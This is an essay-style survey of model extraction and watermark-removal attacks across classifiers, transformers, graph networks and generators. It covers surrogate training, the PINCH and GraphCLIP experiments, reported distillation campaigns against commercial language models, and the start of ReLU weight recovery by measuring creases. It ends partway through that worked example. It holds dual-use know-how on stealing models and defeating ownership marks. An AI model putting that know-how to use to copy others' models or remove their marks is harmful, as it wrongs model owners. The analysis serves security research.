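# Whether model extraction and watermark removal attacks generalise across the main classes of deep learning models

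## Model theft, ownership marks and what it means for an attack to generalise

Model extraction, or model stealing, means copying a trained machine-learning model without its owner's permission. The copy may reproduce only the model's answers, or it may reproduce the model's design or learned parameters. Watermarking is a common way to prove such theft. The owner puts a mark in the model, or in everything it produces, and later looks for that mark in a suspect's product. A removal attack is any change to a model or its output meant to make the mark unreadable while keeping the model or output useful. In practice, extraction and removal go together because owners who sell access over the internet cannot easily stop customers from recording answers, so they rely on proving theft afterwards, and a thief who expects to be accused has a reason to remove the mark from the copy.

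*JudgeStealer* (2026), which presents an attack on language models that grade text, notes that early extraction studies mostly targeted image classifiers. Companies now also sell language models and image generators, whose components partly differ from those of classifiers. It is an open question whether an attack on a small classifier can teach us much about these other models, and the answer depends on which components the attack relies on.

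### The models and their parts

A neural network is a chain of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned numbers (the weights), adds further learned numbers (the biases), and passes each result through a fixed function, the activation. A neuron is one unit of a layer, with its own row of weights. A very common activation is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which returns max(0, x), so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. The graph of a ReLU network is therefore made of flat pieces that meet at creases, and each crease marks the inputs at which one neuron switches on or off. Smooth activations such as GELU and SiLU have nearly the same shape as ReLU but bend gradually, so they leave no creases.

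Convolutional networks, long the standard for images, slide small filters (3 by 3 pixels, say) across the picture and apply the same weights at every position. Pooling layers then shrink the result by keeping either the largest value in each small window (max pooling) or the mean (average pooling). Of the two, only average pooling is linear, which matters a good deal for weight recovery.

Vision transformers and language models share a design, the transformer. It works on a sequence of vectors called tokens, which stand for patches of an image in a vision transformer and for pieces of text in a language model. Its characteristic step is attention, a weighted average over tokens. In the notation of Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, the last token gives token $i$ the weight

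$$\alpha_i=\frac{\exp(u_\ell S u_i^\top)}{\sum_k \exp(u_\ell S u_k^\top)}$$

where $u_i$ is the vector of token $i$, $u_\ell$ that of the last token, and $S$ a matrix that comes from training. A feed-forward network with its own activation follows. In recent models this is often SwiGLU, in which a SiLU branch multiplies a linear one. Normalisation rescales the vectors before each step, and residual connections add each step's input back to its output, so someone who sees only the final output of a block sees attention and feed-forward network mixed together.

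Graph networks take nodes and the links between them as input, for example accounts and the payments between them. In a step called message passing, the network updates each node's vector using the vectors of its neighbours. The output for one node therefore depends on other nodes, so an attacker who queries a node has to supply or guess the nodes and links around it. Image generators produce a picture from noise, a text prompt or another picture. This class includes diffusion models, which remove noise in many small steps, and networks that process photographs, for example by denoising them.

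The model classes also differ in their last layer. A classifier's last layer outputs one raw score per category, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. A language model does the same over its vocabulary to choose the next token. An image generator outputs pixels.

These classes overlap. A convolutional network may use ReLU or a smooth activation, and many diffusion models contain both convolution and attention, so class names only roughly indicate what two models have in common.

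### What an attacker can copy

In functional extraction, an attacker trains a copy (the surrogate) to reproduce the outputs of the model under attack (the victim). The attacker sends inputs to the victim, records its outputs and trains the surrogate on the pairs. This is distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, done without permission. Parameter extraction tries to recover the victim's weights, and architecture extraction tries to recover its design.

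The design details an attacker can try to recover depend on the class of model. For a fully connected network, in which every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer, they are a list of layer widths. For a convolutional layer, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, list the layer type, the filter size, the step by which the filter moves, the padding at the image's edge, the number of output channels, and the type, window and step of the pooling.

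Parameter extraction from answers alone can never promise the very numbers on the owner's disk. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, give the reason for ReLU networks: multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by some positive c, divide its outgoing weights by c, and no input will reveal the change. Attention has a freedom of its own. The matrices that form its scores enter only as a product, so an invertible matrix can slip in between them and cancel out. Zheng and colleagues accordingly recover the product. Success here means weights that compute the same function. (A hardware signal comes from the stored numbers themselves, so for that kind of attack the exact weights are a meaningful target.)

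A surrogate's accuracy is the share of inputs on which it is right, and its fidelity is the share on which it agrees with the victim, right or wrong. One surrogate can be more accurate than another but have lower fidelity. Suppose the victim labels 90 of 100 images correctly, and two surrogates both match it on those 90. On the other ten, surrogate A repeats eight of the victim's mistakes and gets two images right, so its accuracy is 92% and its fidelity is 98%. Surrogate B repeats three mistakes and gets seven right, so its accuracy is 97% and its fidelity is 93%.

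| | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | 90% | – |
| Surrogate A | 92% | 98% |
| Surrogate B | 97% | 93% |

A thief who wants a product to sell should prefer B. Someone who wants to rehearse further attacks, for instance to find images that fool the victim, should prefer A, because it makes the same mistakes as the victim. The highest degree of fidelity is functional equivalence, which means agreement on every possible input. Any lower fidelity figure means little unless we know which inputs it was measured on, since two models can agree on ordinary photographs and disagree on strange ones.

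### Marks, and what counts as proof

Owners can put a watermark in three places. A white-box watermark sits in the weights or internal activations. *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (2023) uses an early scheme by Uchida and colleagues as its example. In that scheme, the owner hides a secret string of bits in the filters of one convolutional layer. An extra term in the training objective adjusts the weights so that the owner can recover the bits with a preset projection matrix. To check a suspect model, the owner needs its weights, which a thief is unlikely to provide.

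An owner can check for a black-box watermark using only a suspect model's outputs. To embed the watermark, the owner trains the original model to give chosen, usually wrong, labels to a secret set of inputs called the trigger set. The watermark success rate is the share of trigger inputs to which the suspect model gives the chosen label.

A box-free watermark is embedded in every output of a generative model. An, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *Box-Free Model Watermarks Are Prone to Black-Box Removal Attacks*, describe the usual construction for image processing. A hiding network adds an invisible mark to each image before it leaves the service, and an extraction network, which the owner trains jointly with the hiding network, recovers the mark from marked images and returns a blank for any others. Box-free marks suit generators but not classifiers, because the label of a ten-class classifier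 carries only slightly more than three bits, while an image has enough pixels to hide a mark. A long passage of text can also carry a mark in its choice of words. Such marks trace the passage to its source, but the survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) judges them insufficient for settling who owns a model.

Removing an ownership mark would be trivial if the thief didn't need the stolen model or output to stay usable. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) treats removing a mark from an output as an optimisation problem, in which the attacker looks for the transformation most likely to defeat detection while keeping a minimum similarity to the original and staying within a limit on resources. The same two limits apply when the thief alters a model's weights.

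Proving theft takes more than detecting a mark. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) summarise 16 ownership schemes as one procedure. Before any dispute, the owner publishes a timestamped cryptographic commitment to the model and its trigger set, which fixes both without disclosing them. A judge later checks that the owner's model gives the chosen answers to the triggers, that the suspect's model gives them at a rate above a threshold, that the commitment is valid, and that it predates any commitment by the suspect. The triggers must also fail to produce those answers on models that other people trained independently for the same task, because otherwise a match would not be evidence of theft.

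Chance matches are easy to rule out. If an unrelated ten-class model matches each chosen label one time in ten, its chance of ten or more matches on 20 triggers is about seven in a million. *DeepTracer* (2025), a watermarking scheme for classifiers, applies the same binomial reasoning to 2,000 samples with a threshold of 20 per cent and finds the chance of an accidental match negligible. But this calculation holds only if the claimant chose the triggers honestly. Liu and colleagues built triggers from adversarial examples, inputs with small perturbations that mislead many independent models in the same way, and made false claims succeed against every scheme they tested, including claims on the model behind Amazon's Rekognition service. Adjusting the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because a low one flags models that weren't stolen and a high one lets a thief avoid detection by weakening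 the watermark slightly.

For generators, the evidence is a string of bits, and the judge counts how many differ from the owner's signature. *An Efficient and Effective Watermarking Scheme* (2026), on video generators, sets up separate statistical tests for whether a video came from the marked model and whether a suspect model is independent of it. In court, an owner needs the second test to reject independence.

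### What the attacker can see and touch

The most restricted service returns only a label. Jagielski and colleagues list four further levels of access, each revealing more than the last: the label with its confidence score, the scores of the top few classes, the scores of all classes, and the raw logits. An attacker who sees logits can measure the victim model's slope by comparing outputs for neighbouring inputs. When the service returns only labels, almost every small change to the input leaves the output unchanged, so weight recovery has to work along the decision boundary, where two classes tie and a tiny change flips the label.

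How freely an attacker can choose inputs matters as much, and papers make widely different assumptions about it. Zheng and colleagues let their attacker submit any real-valued token vectors up to a maximum length. Someone typing into a chatbot cannot do this, because the vocabulary is finite and each entry has a fixed vector. Ordinary 8-bit image files also limit the attacker to 256 values per colour channel, which is coarse for an attack that depends on minute steps. Attackers also have a query budget, which is the number of inputs they can send before rate limits or cost stop them.

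Some attackers have physical access to the device that runs the model. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) considers models inside cameras, drones and cars, where the user cannot read the weights through software but can record the chip's power consumption. A physical or system signal of this kind, such as power, timing or cache use, is called a side channel. Other attackers already have the weights, from a leak or a download. They have nothing left to extract, but they may still want to remove the owner's mark, and they can retrain or prune the model for as long as they like.

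### Three senses of "generalise"

In the simplest sense, an attack generalises if it works on another class of model. Whether it does can depend on a single component. According to Liu and colleagues' work on convolutional networks, Canales-Martínez and colleagues stated in 2024 that the weight-recovery procedure for fully connected ReLU networks works on convolutional ones without modification. Chen and colleagues then pointed out that max pooling interferes. When two values in a pooling window tie for the maximum, the network's output also has a crease there, and an attacker who measures it obtains the difference between two rows of weights instead of a single row. Average pooling adds no such crease. The procedure therefore carried over to some convolutional networks but needed new mathematics for the rest.

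An attack may also generalise by working when the surrogate and victim have different architectures. This matters mainly for functional extraction, since the attacker usually doesn't know the victim's architecture and picks one that suits the task. Testing an attack on many victims isn't enough to show this kind of generalisation. Hackett, Trawicki and colleagues (2022), in *PINCH*, ran extraction attacks against 21 architectures, but the query attack they describe trains a surrogate with the same architecture as the victim. Similarly, in a removal attack, the attacker may develop a remover on stand-in models and then use it on the real one.

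To generalise, an attack must also work with other data, on other hardware and at other numerical precisions. Precision matters because rounding can erase the information an attack relies on. In 16-bit floating point, the next number after 8 is 8.0078125, so a computer that adds 0.003 to 8 gets 8. Measurement noise can also obscure this information. In simulations without noise, Qaiss and colleagues needed 5,000 power recordings to extract a working copy of an eight-layer convolutional network. At realistic noise levels, extracting just the first layer of a model took more than ten million.

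A study can establish one of these without establishing the others. Zheng and colleagues extract a single transformer block at four levels of precision, from 64-bit down to two 16-bit formats, using only the last token's output. They compare their work with a concurrent study by Lin and colleagues, who extract transformers of several layers but use 128-bit arithmetic and see the final vectors of all tokens, so neither result covers the other. Both studies use synthetic models, the largest of Zheng's having about a million parameters, so neither shows that the attack works on a language model in commercial use.

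### A hypothesis about what carries over

The hypothesis that best organises these cases is that an attack should carry over to other models to the extent that they share the property it exploits. Its basis is a 2019 observation by Jagielski and colleagues that functionally equivalent extraction requires model-specific techniques, while attacks that aim for accuracy or fidelity typically use generic learning. Generic learning needs only a model's answers, which every class of model provides.

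Whether an extraction attack generalises across activation functions depends on which property of the function it uses. An attack that searches for creases, where the slope changes abruptly, should work on ReLU and fail on SiLU, which is smooth. But ReLU, GELU and SiLU all satisfy the identity $f(x)-f(-x)=x$, and an attack based on this symmetry doesn't need creases. Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, use it to recover SwiGLU feed-forward blocks by comparing the responses to an input and its negative. The restriction of weight recovery to ReLU networks was therefore a limitation of one method.

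Researchers can test the hypothesis only if they name the property before looking at the results. If an attack succeeded on models without that property, they would have misidentified what it exploits. If it failed on models with the property, that would be stronger evidence against the hypothesis, and the power measurements already come close to such a failure. Every layer's arithmetic leaks in the same way, but Qaiss and colleagues find that the number of recordings needed grows exponentially with depth, partly because the data passing through a network become less varied in the later layers. A shared property may therefore make an attack on a new model possible but still impractical.

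## Copying a model's behaviour through queries

Functional extraction should be the attack most likely to work on all classes of model, because it needs only the victim model's outputs. Experiments mostly support this, with one apparent exception for vision transformers. The largest known cases, against commercial language models, are much harder to judge because almost nobody has published measurements of what the copying achieved.

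### The procedure

The attacker first collects inputs $x_1,\dots,x_N$, where $N$ is no larger than the query budget. They might be public photographs, citation records or programming questions. The attacker sends each input to the victim and stores the answer, $f(x_i)$. The last step is to choose a network $g$ with adjustable weights $\theta$, the surrogate, and train it to minimise its average disagreement with the stored answers:

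$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(g_\theta(x_i),\,f(x_i)\big)$$

The measure of disagreement, $\ell$, depends on the form of the answer. If the victim returns a probability for each category $k$, the usual choice is the cross-entropy, $-\sum_k f_k(x)\log g_k(x)$, which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities coincide. If the victim returns a vector or a picture, squared distance will do. If it returns text, the attacker adds up how improbable the surrogate finds each token $y_t$ of the reply, given the prompt and the tokens before it:

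$$\ell=-\sum_t \log g_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Training follows the slope of $L$ downhill, which requires the attacker to differentiate $g$ but not $f$. With cross-entropy, the slope for the surrogate's logit in category $k$ is $g_k(x)-f_k(x)$. Suppose the victim gives a picture 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for fox and 0.1 for dog, while the surrogate gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The slopes are −0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, so training raises the score for cat and lowers the other two until the outputs match. If the victim returned only the label "cat", the attacker would have to record the answer as 1, 0 and 0. The slopes would then be −0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and training would push the surrogate's probability for cat towards 1, even though the victim's is 0.7.

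In either case, the calculation uses only the victim's recorded answers, which could have come from a convolutional network, a transformer or a person. The procedure therefore doesn't specify the victim's architecture.

The built-in assumptions of the surrogate's architecture do, however, affect how many queries it needs. A convolutional layer applies the same filters across the whole image, so it can recognise a pattern learned in one corner anywhere else without extra training data. A vision transformer has to learn much of this ability from examples. Message passing in a graph network helps when neighbouring nodes are similar and hurts when they aren't.

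Pretraining can make up for an attacker's limited data or knowledge of the victim model. A surrogate that already recognises objects or writes grammatical English needs the victim's answers only to learn how the victim applies those abilities. Public weights exist for most classes of model, so a realistic attacker would rarely train a surrogate from scratch.

The choice of queries also affects how well the surrogate matches the original model. The loss covers only the inputs that the attacker sent, so it does not constrain the surrogate's behaviour on others. Good agreement elsewhere depends on the queries being close to the inputs the surrogate will later receive.

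The victim's answers can also be harder to use when the surrogate has a different design. Two language models may split the same sentence into different tokens, so the attacker cannot compare their probabilities token by token without extra work. The attacker can avoid this problem by passing on only the plain text and splitting it into the surrogate's own tokens, but this loses the victim's probabilities for alternative words.

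### PINCH and the vision transformer

The apparent exception comes from PINCH, a framework that Hackett and colleagues built in 2022 to automate extraction attacks. They combined 21 architectures with four image datasets to make 92 victim models, and ran three extraction attacks on them. DeepSniffer and DeepRecon infer a victim's architecture from hardware signals. Knockoff Nets performs plain functional extraction, with queries sampled at random from a set of images.

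DenseNet161, a convolutional network in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers, was the easiest victim to copy. Fidelity reached 0.95 on MNIST (handwritten digits in ten classes), 0.52 on CIFAR100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and 0.29 on a subset of ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). For the vision transformer, ViT-B/16, fidelity ranged from 0.0 to 0.18. AlexNet and VGG16, two older convolutional networks, were also relatively easy to copy, while the newer ConvNeXt Small and RegNetY-400MF were hard to copy.

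Hackett and colleagues conclude that a complex architecture can by itself hinder extraction, since a model with many weights and operations takes more queries and more training to reproduce. If that were right, it would seriously qualify the idea that functional extraction works on any class of model, and complexity would also be an easy defence.

The networks' sizes do not fit this explanation very well. VGG16, one of the easier models to copy, has about 138 million weights. ViT-B/16 has about 86 million, and RegNetY-400MF, which resisted copying, has about four million. (The "400MF" stands for 400 million operations per image, which is very few for this group.) Hackett and colleagues also found that adding layers within a single family made little difference to fidelity.

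A better explanation for the vision transformer result is that the surrogates started untrained, while the victims, which had the same architecture, used pretrained weights. The ImageNet victims came with weights from a public repository, and the MNIST and CIFAR100 victims were fine-tuned from ImageNet weights. The surrogates learned only from the victims' answers to queries, with 10,000 queries on MNIST, 50,000 on CIFAR100 and 80,000 on ImageNet.

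The attacker's 80,000 images are very few for training a transformer from random weights. The ImageNet training set has about 1.28 million, roughly 16 times as many. Spread over 1,000 classes, the budget allows 80 images per class. If the victim returns only labels, they carry at most about 100 kilobytes of information about it. Everything else must come from the surrogate's design or earlier training, and an untrained vision transformer gets little from either.

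The MNIST result is the strongest evidence that the surrogate failed to train. Fidelity for the vision transformer never exceeded 0.18 on any dataset, including MNIST. A surrogate that always answered "1" would score about 0.11 against an accurate victim. Small networks learn to read these digits almost perfectly, so one that scores 0.18 or less after 10,000 labelled examples has hardly begun to learn. It's hard to see how the victim's architecture could have prevented it from learning.

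Hackett and colleagues also trained every network with a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of ten images. These settings suit older convolutional networks better than transformers, which usually need smaller, more carefully scheduled learning rates. ConvNeXt may have suffered for the same reason, since its designers borrowed many ideas from transformers. The result for RegNetY-400MF is harder to explain, because it is a small convolutional network that people commonly train by conventional methods.

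Two controls would separate resistance to theft from difficulty in training. In the first, the experimenter trains the same architecture from scratch on the same images with their true labels. If that network also fails, the victim's architecture did not cause the failure. In the second, the surrogate starts from public weights, as a real thief's would. This is straightforward for the MNIST and CIFAR100 victims, but the ImageNet victims would require weights from another source, because the obvious public weights are the victim's own.

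Fidelity also fell as the number of classes rose. For DenseNet161 on ImageNet, it fell from 0.41 with ten classes to 0.29 with 1,000. But two models guessing at random would agree one time in ten on ten balanced classes and one time in a thousand on 1,000, so relative to chance, 0.29 is a much better result. Raw fidelity is therefore a poor measure for comparing how much victim models leaked across datasets. Comparisons between architectures on one dataset are fairer, provided all the surrogates were adequately trained.

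A smaller experiment in the same work bears on what a successful surrogate has actually copied. Hackett and colleagues took a four-layer victim trained on the faces of ten celebrities and measured how closely the internal activations of victim and surrogate corresponded as the number of queries grew. The correspondence was closest at 15,000 queries. After that the internals drifted apart again while fidelity went on rising. The attacker's loss compares outputs, and many different sets of weights can produce similar outputs, so nothing in the training keeps the internals together. (An owner who has hidden a mark in the weights should not expect to find it in a surrogate.)

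The surrogate may still reveal information the owner wants to keep private. Hackett and colleagues attacked their surrogates using model inversion, which adjusts an image until the model confidently assigns it to a chosen class. Surrogates with fidelities of 0.83 and 0.95 produced images with features comparable to those from the victim models, including the general shape of a face. On the celebrity data, fidelity levelled off after about 25,000 queries, but the inverted images kept changing.

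### Copying a graph transformer into simpler networks

Xu, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models*, tested what happens when victim and surrogate differ in design, which PINCH could not do. Their victim was GraphCLIP, a graph foundation model, which means its developers trained it on many graphs so that it can handle new ones without further training. Earlier work on stealing graph networks had dealt with small models trained on a single graph.

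GraphCLIP has two encoders. The graph encoder, a 12-layer graph transformer with about 128 million weights, turns a node and its surroundings into a vector, called an embedding. The text encoder, a small public language model, turns sentences into vectors of the same length. During training, the developers kept the text encoder fixed and adjusted the graph encoder until the vector for each piece of graph was close to the vector for its written summary. To classify a node, the system compares its vector with the vectors of sentences such as "a paper about deep learning" and chooses the closest.

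The written summaries are private and expensive to produce, which might seem to protect the model. Xu and colleagues get by without them. Their attacker submits pieces of public graphs, records the vectors that the graph encoder returns, and trains a surrogate to return the same ones, with squared distance as the only loss:

$$L=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|g_{\text{attack}}(v_i)-g_{\text{victim}}(v_i)\big\|_2^2$$

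The attacker then attaches the public text encoder to the surrogate to get a complete copy of the system. This works because the victim's vectors are already aligned with the text encoder's, so a surrogate that reproduces the victim's vectors is aligned too.

Xu and colleagues give a bound that makes this precise. Suppose the surrogate's vector for each queried node is less than ε from the victim's, and each new node has a queried node that both encoders place less than ε from it. The surrogate's vector for the new node is then less than ε from its vector for the queried node, which is less than ε from the victim's vector for the queried node, which is less than ε from the victim's vector for the new node. The two encoders therefore differ by less than 3ε on the new node. If the victim and surrogate choose different labels, whose text vectors are a distance κ apart, the surrogate scores its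 own label above the victim's by less than 3κε, which is at most 6ε when the text vectors have length one.

The two models must therefore agree whenever the victim's margin for its top label is larger than 3κε. The argument doesn't depend on either encoder's architecture, but both assumptions have to hold in practice. One fails if the surrogate is too weak to fit the queried vectors, and the other fails if the queries leave parts of the graph uncovered.

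The experiments used three surrogates. One was a smaller graph transformer of the same type as the victim, with about 11 million parameters. The others were a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, and a graph convolutional network (GCN), which weights neighbours by a fixed rule. Both had only three layers. The table gives each surrogate's fidelity, averaged over seven graphs that neither the attacker nor the victim had trained on.

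| Surrogate | Weights | Queries from the victim's training graphs | Same graphs, most node attributes guessed | Queries from other public graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph transformer | 11.1 million | 86% | 90% | 83% |
| GAT | 2.9 million | 83% | 84% | 79% |
| GCN | 0.95 million | 80% | 82% | 68% |

With good queries, a simple network with less than a hundredth of the victim's weights matched the victim's output four times out of five. Training took about five minutes for the largest surrogate and under two for the smallest, compared with 56 hours for the victim. This is fairly direct evidence that an attacker does not need the victim's architecture to copy a graph transformer. It also makes it more likely that the resistance reported in PINCH was due to the surrogates.

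Matching the architecture improved fidelity but not accuracy. The graph transformer agreed with the victim most often, but its average accuracy was 58%, compared with the victim's 62%. The GAT and the GCN agreed with the victim less often but came within a point of its accuracy. Xu and colleagues suggest that a smaller model may smooth over some of the victim's errors, which would explain how a surrogate can beat its victim on particular graphs. The simpler designs would therefore be enough for an attacker who only wants a working product. The graph transformer was also nearly four times the size of the GAT, so the experiments do not separate the effect of size from that of design.

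In the middle column of results, the attacker knew the attributes of only 10% of the nodes in most graphs, and 1% in the largest. It filled in the missing attributes by averaging those of nearby nodes. Fidelity rose slightly. It is unclear why guessed attributes would work better than real ones, but the result indicates that an attacker can manage with a very partial view of a graph, provided that neighbours tend to be alike. Xu and colleagues warn that the averaging may fail on graphs where they are not.

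The last column shows how architecture and data interact. When the attacker had to query with other public graphs, the graph transformer lost three points of fidelity and the GCN lost 12. The interaction was even clearer in three surrogates trained only on answers about Reddit, the discussion site. On a graph from Instagram, another social network, they reached 96%, 93% and 93%, so the choice of architecture hardly mattered. On Cora, a graph of scientific papers, they scored 61%, 66% and 37%. Queries that resemble the data the surrogate will eventually be used on seem to make up for a poor choice of architecture. Without that resemblance, the surrogate's behaviour depends on its built-in assumptions.

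Tests with small query budgets also support this. The attacker wanted surrogates for victim models on three academic graphs, mostly about computer science. With 1,000 queries from a large graph of arXiv papers, the GAT reached an average fidelity of 83%, and its accuracy of 67% was within a percentage point of the victim's. Fidelity was still above 78% with 250 queries and above 73% with 100. But with 1,000 queries from PubMed, a graph of medical papers, fidelity was only about 64%, lower than with 100 arXiv queries.

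Querying with PubMed failed even though the victim had trained on it. Similarity between the queries and the graphs the surrogate would later work on mattered more than whether the queries came from the victim's training data. In terms of the bound, querying medical papers left too many computer science papers without a queried neighbour. When the attacker took 100 queries from the target graph, this problem disappeared, and surrogates came close to the victim on that graph and sometimes surpassed it.

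This result still covers only one victim, under conditions that favoured the attacker. The victim returned whole embeddings, each of which gave the surrogate hundreds of numbers to match. A service that returned only the name of the best category would reveal far less per query. Xu and colleagues leave even the intermediate case, a service that returns similarity scores, to future work. The attacker also knew which text encoder to attach.

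Xu and colleagues argue that the same attack should work on any system that aligns an encoder for another kind of data, such as images, audio or three-dimensional scans, with a public text encoder. The reasoning looks sound, since the bound involves only vectors and the distances between them. The argument is most likely to fail in assuming that queries can cover the space of photographs or recorded speech as efficiently as they covered citation graphs, and this needs to be tested by experiment. Image generators pose a different problem. Each query returns a whole picture, which carries a lot of information, but the same query can return a different picture each time, so the attacker has to copy a range of possible outputs rather than the single output a classifier would require.

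### Distillation of commercial language models

For language models, the evidence comes mainly from companies and governments describing attacks they say they have detected. These reported attacks use far more queries than laboratory experiments do. Google reported one campaign of more than 100,000 requests against its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese companies that together generated over 16 million exchanges with its Claude model through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

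| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the queries targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading against a rubric, censorship-safe answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning and tool use, coding and data analysis, operating a computer, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use and orchestration |

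(In "agentic" work, a model carries out a task over many steps, for instance by running programs and reacting to the results.) These counts are not comparable with the query budgets of the experiments above, because one exchange with a language model can contain thousands of tokens and the surrogate learns from each.

The targets also show that the attackers did more than imitate replies. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric, so that Claude served as a reward model. The surrogate writes its own answer, the victim scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The surrogate learns to produce answers that the victim scores highly, without having to reproduce the victim's sentences. This is a form of functional extraction that uses a score in place of the stored answer. According to Anthropic, distillers also use a victim to generate tens of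 thousands of tasks for the surrogate to train on.

In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of exchanges, starting by late 2024. The six are the three Anthropic had accused, plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies claim, for example, that Moonshot trained Kimi-K2 on data from GPT-4o and Kimi-K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, and that MiniMax took reasoning and software engineering abilities from Claude and Gemini for its M2 model.

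eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the allegations on September 9. The ministry said they lacked factual and legal grounds and called distillation a neutral and widely used technique. Later that month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation, first seen in early July, to obtain its models' protected reasoning, which the models produce while working out an answer and OpenAI withholds from users. OpenAI connected part of the operation to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the connection. Anthropic says it has high confidence in its own attributions, which rest on network addresses, request metadata and,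 in some cases, corroboration from other companies. Outsiders cannot check most of this, and the accusing companies compete with the accused.

The NSA, CISA and the FBI say DeepSeek distilled data from 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. At least one detail of this account cannot be right as stated, because the agencies' list of models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek may have used these two for later versions that kept the same names, but it could not have used them for the original R1, which came out in early 2025.

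Even if every attribution is correct, the disclosures are weak evidence of how well the copying worked. The NSA, CISA and FBI infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy, but the number of queries is a poor guide to what a surrogate gained from them, as the PubMed result shows on a small scale. Language models also learn from trillions of tokens of other text before any distillation, so the accused companies' models would have had considerable abilities without it. Only those companies could measure how much their models gained from the victims' answers, by training the same model with and without them.

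The disclosures also do not establish fidelity. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the White House official Michael Kratsios wrote in an April memo that the campaigns let foreign actors release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. Either successful distillation or independent progress would produce matching scores.

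The campaigns provide even less evidence about architecture. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba publish the designs of many of their models, while the designs of Claude, Gemini and most versions of GPT are secret. The agencies' list for Moonshot includes one exception, GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI released publicly. The distillers evidently thought it worthwhile to collect answers without knowing what kind of network had produced them. By Anthropic's account, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, which suggests that switching targets took little or no adjustment. This agrees with the theory, but all these models are probably transformers of some sort, so even complete success would show only that distillation works between variants of one class.

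This evidence barely covers image generation. NSA, CISA and FBI list Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, two names for the same Google image generator, among the models Moonshot used. But they say Moonshot took abilities in software engineering, mathematics and training methods from the listed models, and these have little to do with generating images.

The only controlled comparison concerns what kind of answer the attacker collects. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) argues that exact reasoning traces are especially important to protect for cybersecurity. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) describes the experiment behind this claim. OpenAI trained some copies of a base model on a stronger model's complete reasoning, and others on the summaries that users can see together with the final answers. The copies trained on complete reasoning generally scored higher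 on cybersecurity benchmarks. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) adds that this advantage appeared after supervised training followed by a light round of reinforcement learning.

This fits the graph experiments, in which a victim that returned whole embeddings was very easy to copy. A full reasoning trace gives the surrogate many intermediate steps to imitate, and a summary leaves most of them out. The benchmarks measure ability, so we do not know whether the better students also agreed with their teacher more often. All the students began from the same base model, so the experiment did not test how much the student's architecture matters. Repeating it with students of several architectures, and with one group that received no teacher data, would supply much of the information missing from reports of real campaigns.

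## Recovering exact weights through queries

Parameter extraction recovers a model's weights mostly by measurement and algebra. Unlike a trained surrogate, the rebuilt model should match the victim even on inputs far from the attacker's queries. Much of the work comes from cryptographers, who treat the weights as a secret key and the model as a cipher they can query. Their attacks now work on convolutional networks and parts of transformers. But each attack depends on the exact arithmetic inside the victim, so handling a new component has usually required new mathematics.

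### What a crease reveals

Take a network with two inputs and one neuron:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-x_2-1)$$

The attacker can evaluate $f$ anywhere but doesn't know the numbers in it. The first job is to find a point on the crease, where the neuron switches on. The attacker fixes $x_2$ at 1 and varies $x_1$. Near $x_1=0$ the output is 0 and flat. Near $x_1=3$ it is 12 and rises by 6 per unit. The two straight lines, extended towards each other, meet at $x_1=1$, so (1, 1) lies on the crease. (If several creases lay in between, the output at the meeting point would usually differ from the prediction, and the attacker would split the interval and try again.)

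The attacker then takes a small step δ in both directions from this point and computes the second difference, $f(x+\delta)+f(x-\delta)-2f(x)$. On a flat piece of the graph this is zero, because the two changes cancel. On a crease, only one of the two steps turns the neuron on. For a neuron with incoming weights $w$ and outgoing weight $a$, the result is

$$f(x+\delta)+f(x-\delta)-2f(x)=a\,|w\cdot\delta|$$

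which equals $|a(w\cdot\delta)|$ up to the sign of $a$. In the example, $f(1,1)=0$, and three steps are enough:

| Step δ | f(x+δ) | f(x−δ) | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.01, 0) | 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 |
| (0, 0.01) | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
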